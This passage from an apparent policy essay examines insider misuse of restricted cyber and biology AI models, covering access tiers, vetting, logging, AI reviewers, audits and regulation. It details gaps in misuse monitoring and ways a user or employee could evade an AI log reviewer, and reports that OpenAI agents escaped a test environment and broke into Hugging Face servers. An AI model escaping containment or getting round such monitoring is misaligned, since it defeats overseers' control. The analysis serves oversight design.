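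Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators or a standards body, rather than AI companies, control access through three tiers. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones. Frontier models would go only to vetted organisations, with full logging and a way to revoke access. An independent body would assess each model's abilities, autonomy, purpose and risks, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicated. The scheme covers people who use a model after its release, so it wouldn't restrict the developer's own staff.

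Outside testers need unusual access because refusals can conceal what a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three levels of access, from asking the model questions to examining and retraining it. They acknowledge that a malicious tester could carry out a cyberattack with a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse requests. To limit this risk, they propose temporary accounts, logs of testers' activity, screening of personnel, and an interface that lets testers study the model without holding its weights. They think such measures can probably contain the risk, and cite other industries that give auditors sensitive access. That is plausible for leaks but less clear for misuse, because reading a bank's files doesn't give an auditor a tool for attacking other banks, while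 access to a model could give a tester a tool for attacking others.

### What entry checks can predict

The NSA's cleared staff and the sworn police officers, some of whom were in command, had passed entry checks. Those checks can establish who somebody is and whether they have been caught before, which is very useful for keeping out criminals who pose as security researchers. They are much worse at predicting what an honest applicant will do after a divorce, a grievance or a large debt.

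Proof of skill doesn't help prevent insider misuse and may make it worse. The evidence Anthropic asks for before granting Red Team Access shows that a team knows how to break into systems. Teams need to show this, but the same evidence also selects the people who could do the most damage. Peter Williams, the Trenchant executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker, would have passed almost any test of competence.

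Checks at entry also flag far more honest people than future offenders, because misuse is rare. Suppose 5 of 5,000 people seeking access would eventually misuse a model, and a background check flagged half of those five and only 5% of everyone else, which is far more accurate than any known check of this kind. It would flag two or three future offenders and about 250 honest people. A company that turned away everyone flagged would exclude about 5% of its customers' staff and still admit half the offenders.

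Checks that continued after entry did better in the surveillance cases, notably the NSA's polygraphs. Requiring a bank's security team to take polygraphs to use an AI model would be unreasonable and is unlikely to happen. OpenAI's biology customers must report material changes to their application, but a researcher's money troubles wouldn't count as one. The user's employer is best placed to notice such a change, but Anthropic's Red Team customers need only attest that they run background checks, and the attestation doesn't cover how often they repeat them.

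### When the customer supervises itself

Approving an organisation means trusting whoever runs it, which at Braselton would have been the offending police chief. Anthropic counts every console administrator towards the limit on users, so a boss with access counts too. But the rule doesn't make anyone responsible for monitoring how the boss uses that access.

Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to have advance permission for each test from someone with authority over the system, which is what separates a security test from an attack. But the team confirms this when it applies, much as police departments promised Flock that they would run searches only for real investigations. Flock has since decided to require case codes. An AI company could similarly require a reference for each test and the name of the person who authorised it, then phone a sample of those people. Some clients would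 object, since they may not want a third party to know which systems they are testing. The checks could start with the top tiers, where misuse would do the most harm and the number of users is limited.

OpenAI's 24-hour rule depends on customers reporting themselves. Self-reporting worked poorly at the FBI, where field offices volunteered only a handful of the improper searches that a full review found. OpenAI's biology terms also make the customer pay if a third party brings a claim over misuse of the customer's access. This gives the customer a strong reason to prevent misuse, but also another reason not to report it.

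One advantage of the programmes over spyware licences is that the company can refuse certain kinds of customer in advance. Anthropic considers whether somebody could divert a capability or compel a customer to hand it over, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Williams's employer sold exploits to governments, so it would probably have faced harder questions than a bank would. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic applies this caution consistently, because it doesn't publish its decisions.

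### Contractors and shared logins

The Discord group that reached Mythos through a contractor's account in April would have had more trouble using someone else's Red Team account. Red Team customers must now have phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Their administrators can add only people from the team named in the application, and an outside testing firm must apply for its own approval instead of using its client's. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September and accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

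These measures should end most casual sharing, because a physical key can't be posted in a chat the way a password can. But an approved tester could still type in a request for a friend, as the Hall County deputy did for a co-worker.

The contractor in the April incident was evaluating models for Anthropic, not buying security tools from it, so these customer rules might not have applied. Expiring accounts and access limited to particular models, which Charnock and colleagues recommend, fit that case better. If the employee had no permission to use Mythos, an account restricted to the models under evaluation would have kept the whole group out, even if they guessed where the model was.

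Someone also has to revoke the access of people who leave or fall under suspicion, which the police in Akron failed to do. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application for GPT-Rosalind, requires customers to revoke access promptly. Accounts that expired every few months unless a manager renewed them would be safer, because a forgotten account would then close instead of staying open.

### Investors and executives

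None of the programmes' published rules mentions the AI companies' own investors, directors or executives. The rules bind customers, and they would stop a customer from handing out accounts as Clearview did. A bank with Red Team Access can't give its chairman's friend a login, because the friend is not on the named team. But Clearview's founders handed out the accounts themselves, and an AI company's leaders could do the same without going through a customer programme.

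This may never have happened at an AI company, and an investor could have a good reason to see a restricted model demonstrated before putting in money. To avoid Clearview's trouble with open-ended accounts, an AI company could require executives to request access through the same system as everyone else, with a stated purpose and an end date, and could have an employee operate the model when demonstrating restricted functions. These rules would cost very little, but a chief executive could still overrule them, so a board member or outside auditor would need to be able to see the exceptions.

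### Staff inside the companies

Two old ideas from computer security apply to AI companies' own employees. Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work needs. Two-person approval means a second person must agree before someone does something dangerous, such as copying model weights or removing a model's refusals.

Williams could copy exploits to a portable drive by himself. A rule that two people must approve any copying would have forced him to recruit or deceive a colleague. But he was the general manager, and subordinates usually approve their boss's requests, so the second person has to report to somebody else.

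The FBI's searches for Americans fell by about 90% in the year a law began to require prior approval, which is some evidence that approval changes behaviour. Other rules had tightened just before, so approval doesn't account for the whole drop. Nor does the drop show whether approval stops deliberate offenders.

An AI company can't have a colleague approve every prompt, since one test may involve thousands. It could instead require a colleague's approval for each project that needs a helpful-only model, with a fixed list of people and a date when the model becomes unavailable. The colleague would then review the decisions where a mistake matters.

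Even with these controls, a skilled employee might get through. Anthropic admitted in February that its security standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders, yet it tells customers to treat its cyber access like any other privileged access and to keep each tier in a separate workspace. OpenAI asks biology customers to divide up sensitive duties and put someone in charge of insider threats. Such controls matter more for the people who can change the safeguards for everybody than for any one customer's staff. Both companies could reasonably be asked to attest that they take the same measures, and to let an outsider check.

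### The cost of keeping people out

Anthropic says Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Some were probably hard to fix, and finding a flaw doesn't by itself make anyone safer. But given how many they found, defenders without such a model are probably missing a lot of flaws.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many approved defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's earlier security model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, even for users OpenAI had already vetted. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but now takes longer because of demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

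The entry requirements also favour established firms. A testing company registered only a few months ago can't qualify through the route for small firms, however good its staff. Independent testers can't apply for Red Team Access or, ordinarily, for Daybreak Red. Both companies have reasons for this, since an organisation has a reputation to lose and somebody inside it might report misuse. But some of the best vulnerability researchers work alone.

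Biologists waited longer for access. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said researchers in those fields were limited to its weaker Opus models while the company worked with the government on an access scheme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for legitimate research.

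OpenAI's own test suggests that the companies could be fairly generous with access to their lowest tiers. If Blue raised the completion of dangerous requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%, admitting many more people to it would add little risk, at least for that model. Tight limits matter for Red Team Access, Specialized Access and Daybreak Red, where delays are easier to justify. The balance between access and risk may change with stronger models. OpenAI already gives Blue users no reduction in safeguards on GPT-6.2, which partly defeats the tier's purpose.

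### Few holders or many

Shortening the list of approved users should reduce petty misuse, but it also makes a place on the list more valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. The AI companies decide who gets that access while selling security products of their own. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2, but the company doesn't yet accept applications from firms whose products would let customers prompt the model. There is a good safety reason for this rule, since Anthropic has never vetted those customers. The rule also protects Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counts. OpenAI shares more, letting firms such as CrowdStrike and Cisco build its models into their products.

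Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the best long-term home for work like Glasswing. The regulators Toh and Jain propose would remove the commercial conflict as well, but they would also put the list in the hands of officials, who may control their own overseers, as in Poland. Splitting the job would be safer. An independent body could write the criteria and hear appeals from firms that were turned down, while several competing companies continued to grant access, so that no single company or ministry could shut out a rival.

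### The Pentagon dispute

Governments are the hardest customers to restrict, because they write the law that defines misuse. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In 2026, it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence work on national-security grounds. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

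Anthropic sued in March, in two courts, because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation unlawful. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said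 it disagreed and was considering further review.

The government's best argument was about trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). An army that builds a model into its systems has reason to worry about a supplier that may add conditions later. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, also answer to voters for how the country fights. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that doesn't trust a product can stop buying it, which is a much milder remedy than blacklisting. That seems largely right, since distrust of a supplier explains ending a contract better than telling other contractors not to use the product.

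The FBI read its search rules leniently, and the Polish government defended its use of Pegasus as lawful. In both cases officials were interpreting the limits on their own conduct, which is the weakness of a contract that allows "all lawful purposes". A contract that names forbidden uses gives the supplier grounds to object even when the customer's lawyers consider a use legal, so Anthropic's two conditions were worth asking for.

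They would have been hard to enforce. A supplier probably sees little of what a military or intelligence customer does with a model on its own networks, and would have to learn of a breach from a leak or a newspaper, as NSO did with its customers. The OpenAI deal also suggests that one company can achieve little alone. A government that can turn to a competitor the same day doesn't have to accept the first supplier's terms, unless several suppliers hold to the same ones or Congress writes them into law.

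### Government use and export limits

Governments nevertheless use restricted models, and the NSA, part of the Pentagon, is reportedly among the users. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reported in June that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit the flaws immediately. Testing one's own classified systems is the defensive work the programme was designed for, but the same skill would find flaws in the systems of a foreign government or an opposition party.

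Anthropic asks a government red team for roughly what it asks of a company's in-house team, except proof of a wider security programme. The team names its leader, gives its approximate size, shows some evidence of skill and confirms that someone with authority approves each test. These checks would work reasonably well against a lone employee but would be useless against misuse ordered from above, because the minister who ordered the attack would also approve it. OpenAI has a separate application for governments and has given selected American and allied agencies GPT-Rosalind for public health and biodefence, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

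Washington has also cut off other people's access. In June, soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government imposed export controls on both over cybersecurity concerns. Digit.fyi reported that Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5 was unavailable, then restored it to some American organisations once the government agreed. The ban lasted several weeks, and ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations after it ended. Security leaders had urged the government to lift the controls, arguing that they put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

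The controls gave officials a say over access that no AI company could override, and some of that influence remains in the joint reviews for Specialized Access. The controls make some sense as protection against espionage but do very little against insider misuse. A nationality rule might have kept out Williams, an Australian, but nearly everyone else in the surveillance cases misused a system that belonged to their own country or employer.

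## Logging and review for AI models, tested against the record

Once an AI company has approved a user, its main protection against misuse is its log of what that user does. Search logs helped prosecutors convict police officers, but usually only after a victim had complained. Whether AI companies' logs work better depends on what they leave out, how long the companies keep them and who reads them.

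### What the companies keep

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, a user may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Software scans the stored data, and a few approved employees can open a conversation, for instance after the software flags it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days but may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*. OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse.

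Many businesses dislike this, especially banks, law firms and hospitals, whose rules limit who may see their information. Some had zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company stores nothing after answering. Both companies have since designed ways to look for misuse without their employees reading customers' data.

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who sees a flag |
|---|---|---|
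| Anthropic, standard for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, temporary exemption for Fable | Nobody, except conversations that Anthropic's software flags | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses, in its own cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, standard | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
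| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI in a form only the customer can decrypt | The customer sees the full alert; OpenAI sees its category and severity |

Customers with access to hacking capabilities get less privacy than ordinary businesses, which seems right. The exemption in Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies only to Fable, so a customer would need Anthropic's express permission to use Mythos without retention. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak programme doesn't include zero retention. A customer that has zero retention separately must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

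Thirty days is short compared with how long misuse went unnoticed in the surveillance cases. Police in Shively could find searches from four months earlier because Flock keeps its logs permanently, whereas an AI company would have had only the last month. But storing full conversations for years would create another risk, since a security tester's sessions describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A company could instead keep a less detailed record for several years, showing which account used which tier, when and against what target. Some customers already have longer records, because Anthropic by default stores transcripts of certain business sessions on users' own machines for six years.

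OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, but its terms promise the customer written notice first. If the manager who receives that notice is the suspect, the notice will alert them.

Logs are harder for a developer to reach when its model runs on someone else's equipment. On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Anthropic's list of platforms covered by its retention rule doesn't include classified government networks. On those networks the agency probably holds the logs, so its own inspector general would have to find any misuse. A model that a customer downloads and runs on its own machines need not send its developer any logs. This matters more for openly released models and stolen weights than for Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber, which customers normally reach through a company's servers.

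### What the logs missed

The FBI's contact filter ran searches that the system never recorded. Anthropic disclosed a larger gap of the same kind in an August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to a reviewer. Roughly 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even less capable attackers.

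Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also wrote that finding the gap made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

An outside tip in April 2026 exposed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for calling the models directly, and used it on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The timing fits the Discord group that Bloomberg reported on, though The Next Web doesn't connect the two. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks, apparently without triggering an alert from the company's own monitoring.

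Anthropic's records of its own employees have gaps too. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, and of proposed changes to the company's code. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed the August report, this monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls should prevent accidents, as the FBI's new default did, but they may not stop an employee who does it on purpose.

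IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. After an employee's session with a coding agent ends, a model reviews the agent's actions and reasoning and sends suspicious cases to people. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security rules. A dishonest employee's agent would be doing what the employee intended, so only the check against security rules could catch that person.

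### Reasons and permission

Approved users don't have to give a reason for each request. Under Daybreak, a request through OpenAI's developer interface specifies the access tier, but not whose system the user is testing. If users had to enter a reason, they would probably often write "testing", much as Norfolk police often wrote "inv" in their log. A prompt is more informative than a plate number because the user has to describe the task, but a description can't prove that the user has permission to test the system.

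In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks the model to exploit a known flaw to run a harmless command on a named live server. The model for ordinary approved users offers to help with a safe check instead, while the more permissive model writes the attack and verifies it by breaking into a test service. The request would read the same whether or not the server's owner had agreed to the test.

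Police misuse such as 10,000 searches for one car is much easier to spot than misuse of a hacking model, because hardly any honest police work requires looking up the same plate that often. An honest security tester may attack one network thousands of times in a week, at night, and try to avoid being noticed, because the client wants to know whether its defenders would notice an attack.

The log would be much more useful if it listed the targets the customer had permission to attack. Software could then flag an attack on anything else without guessing what the user intended. A customer that didn't want to share this list with an AI company could keep it in its own cloud account, next to the conversations. Because a dishonest tester might add a false target, the system's owner or a second employee would have to confirm each entry.

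### How many flags would be right

As an illustration, suppose a company has 10,000 approved users and 1 in 2,800 of them, or three or four people, misuses the model. That was roughly the minimum rate among Flock's users. A detector that catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users would flag about 3 misusers and 100 honest users. Only about 3% of the people flagged would be misusers. The table shows how that share changes under other assumptions.

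| What the company acts on | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 3.2 | 100 | 3% |
| Two flags from detectors whose mistakes are unrelated | 2.9 | 1 | 74% |
| Two flags, when half of the honest users flagged once are flagged again | 2.9 | 50 | 5% |
| One flag, if 1 in 140 users misuses the model | 64 | 99 | 39% |

A detector can be worth having even if 97% of its flags are wrong. If checking a flag takes an hour, one person could check all 103 in under three weeks. Honest users lose nothing as long as the company treats a flag as a reason to investigate, not grounds for cutting off access. But if the detector ran every week with the same error rates, it would produce about 100 wrong flags to check each week, and if its mistakes were random, it would flag about four in ten honest users at least once over a year.

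A second signal helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Requiring two such flags would lower the share of misusers caught from 90% to 81%, but almost no honest users would be flagged. In security work the mistakes probably are related, because someone whose job is attacking networks will tend to look suspicious to any detector. Repetition exposes dishonest police officers, but it has the same weakness in security work, because nearly all honest testers would also attack one network fifty times. The most useful second signals don't depend on the style of the work. Examples are a target missing from the approved list, a login from an unfamiliar device or a complaint from the network's owner.

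### AI as a reviewer

When Anthropic discovered the gap on its contractor platforms, it had about 133 million exchanges to check. A person reading one a minute would have needed more than a thousand working years. Instead, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had typed for harmful biological content. An AI reviewer can also check confidential work without showing it to a person.

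Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

This was a good way to look for misuse by contractors, but it would have been a poor way to look for it among employees. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's teams, presumably because asking dangerous questions is part of their job. An employee with bad intentions would have been in that group. The article also doesn't mention a check of the transcripts that the model had passed as harmless, which Anthropic would need to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. Dangerous biology is also probably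 easier to recognise in a transcript than an unauthorised security test.

Users will also adapt to an AI reviewer. The Menasha officer allegedly labelled his searches "welfare" checks, and a tester who knows that a model reads the log can similarly invent a client to make their use look legitimate. An employee who helps run the reviewer could change its instructions or exclude an account from review.

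The company also controls its AI reviewer. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and had it review the draft of the August report. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident. To its credit, Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. But Anthropic also chose the reviewer, decided what the model could read, and could have withheld the review.

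### Who reads the flags

Under Anthropic's standard rules, its own staff review what customers do, so a customer's security chief who misuses the model can't block the review. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives up some of that independence. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that flags will go directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's employees. FIS, a financial technology company in Project Glasswing, plans to have flags sent to its own security team.

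There are good reasons for this design. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, many in industries with strict rules on who may see legal or medical records. The customer's own staff know whether a test had permission, while Anthropic's reviewers would have to ask. So the design should work well against a single dishonest tester but poorly against the head of the security team.

OpenAI's system keeps more of a check on the customer's managers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how the company learns the type and severity of a suspected misuse without seeing the conversation. The company can use that information to decide whether to act, but the information is limited, since "cyber attack, severe" might describe an approved test. Either company could improve its system by sending each serious flag to two separate offices at the customer,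 such as the security team and internal audit, and requiring a written answer.

Competition between the companies tends to favour less scrutiny, because a customer with a choice will often prefer the supplier that sees less of its data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's offer with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

Outsiders see only what AI companies publish. In September Anthropic (2026) released a report on some of the misuse it had found since December 2025, but the company chose the cases. The American government publishes a yearly count of the FBI's searches on Americans. AI companies could publish how many approved users they have, how many flags their staff reviewed and how many users they removed, without revealing anything about any customer's work.

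### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies normally have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how an AI developer could set one up. The team could test the models, the systems around them (such as logging and access controls), or management decisions, such as who can override a safety rule.

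The systems around a model are probably the best place to start an audit for insider misuse. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills, and that their findings stay valid longer than the results of model tests, which go out of date as people find new jailbreaks. If an auditor had typed a dangerous biology question into Anthropic's contractor platform in May 2025 and then looked for it in the log, they would probably have found the gap that day.

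The company must also choose between its own auditors and an outside firm. Its own auditors keep secrets inside the company but may hesitate to criticise their employer, while an outside firm is more independent but gives more people sensitive access. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with a chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists for particular jobs. Because an auditor who can read every log is also an insider, their suggestion that auditors work with sensitive material in a controlled room or through accounts that expire is sensible.

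Reporting to the board would have helped at Trenchant, where Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. It would help less if the suspect were a founder who dominated the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. According to The Next Web, the trust had not done so by August.

### What companies must tell regulators

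The table gives the duties most relevant to insiders under two American state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Delaney and colleagues describe the Californian and European rules. The New York dates and deadlines come from The Paypers, a news site.

| Rules | Apply from | Reports go to | Duties that bear on insiders | Deadline for serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
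| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks from internal use of models; report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | Nearly the same as California's | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | When a company signs it | European AI Office | Protect against insider threats; describe security measures and how the company uses its models; report to the board on whether its risk controls work | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

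Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028, and until then state AI laws rely mainly on companies' descriptions of their own controls.

These laws are likely to miss most insider misuse. The Californian and New York provisions on internal use concern catastrophic risk, so an engineer who used a model to break into a former partner's phone would probably not appear in any report. Delaney and colleagues point out that both states require a company to follow its own plan but set no minimum standard for that plan. The EU code explicitly refers to insider threats, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Other developers still have to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

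Delaney and colleagues propose a fuller report on insiders, organised around means, motive and opportunity. A company would disclose how many people have access to its internal models, whether it logs every interaction with them, and whether it searches those logs for unusual patterns. It would also report how many employees its security staff had flagged, how it responded, and any breaches of security rules, including innocent ones. The company would have 14 days to send an update if a serious incident undermined its argument that its internal use was safe. It would also have to give the strongest counterarguments to its conclusions.

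The proposal would send this part to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the monitoring could help a dishonest employee avoid it. That is reasonable, and Flock keeps its detection criteria secret for the same reason. But secrecy would prevent the public from seeing a bad report, so much would depend on the regulator's ability to judge it, as the proposal acknowledges. A regulator could at least publish totals across all companies.

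### Colleagues

Colleagues can notice things no log contains, such as a remark about an ex-wife or a tester who seems oddly interested in a company that isn't a client. In the surveillance record, they played a small part in exposing misuse, mainly in one NSA case and in making public an NSO employee's misuse of Pegasus.

Reporting a colleague is easier when employees have a safe way to do it. Delaney and colleagues recommend confidential channels for employees who think somebody is trying to manipulate or coerce them, and the same channels could take reports about colleagues. California's law also protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

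Heavy monitoring can discourage employees from reporting safety failures. An employee preparing a complaint may open files outside their usual work, copy documents and contact outsiders, and a detector designed to catch spies would flag all of that. If managers control the detector, employees may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details.

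Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to a letter from the three, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

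The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, because OpenAI has published neither what Korbak sent nor what the rules allowed. Since OpenAI had invited METR in, talking to METR's staff was within the purpose of his access, but he could still have shared something METR had no permission to see. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the material confidential, but it could let someone independent compare it with the rules.

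The researchers also wrote in their letter that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had chilled a culture in which staff spoke freely and disagreed openly about safety. They have an interest in saying so, but the worry is plausible whichever side is right about the sharing. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to say to an evaluator, and they may also hesitate to report a manager who is misusing a model.

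OpenAI could reduce this effect while keeping its secrecy rules. Before an evaluator starts work, the company could write down what staff may share and name someone outside the research managers' chain of command to answer questions quickly. It could also keep the team that looks for model misuse away from safety complaints, and require the board's approval before anyone searches the messages of an employee who has made one. The approval requirement would slow the investigation of a real spy who had filed a complaint as cover, so the board would need a way to approve urgent searches within hours.
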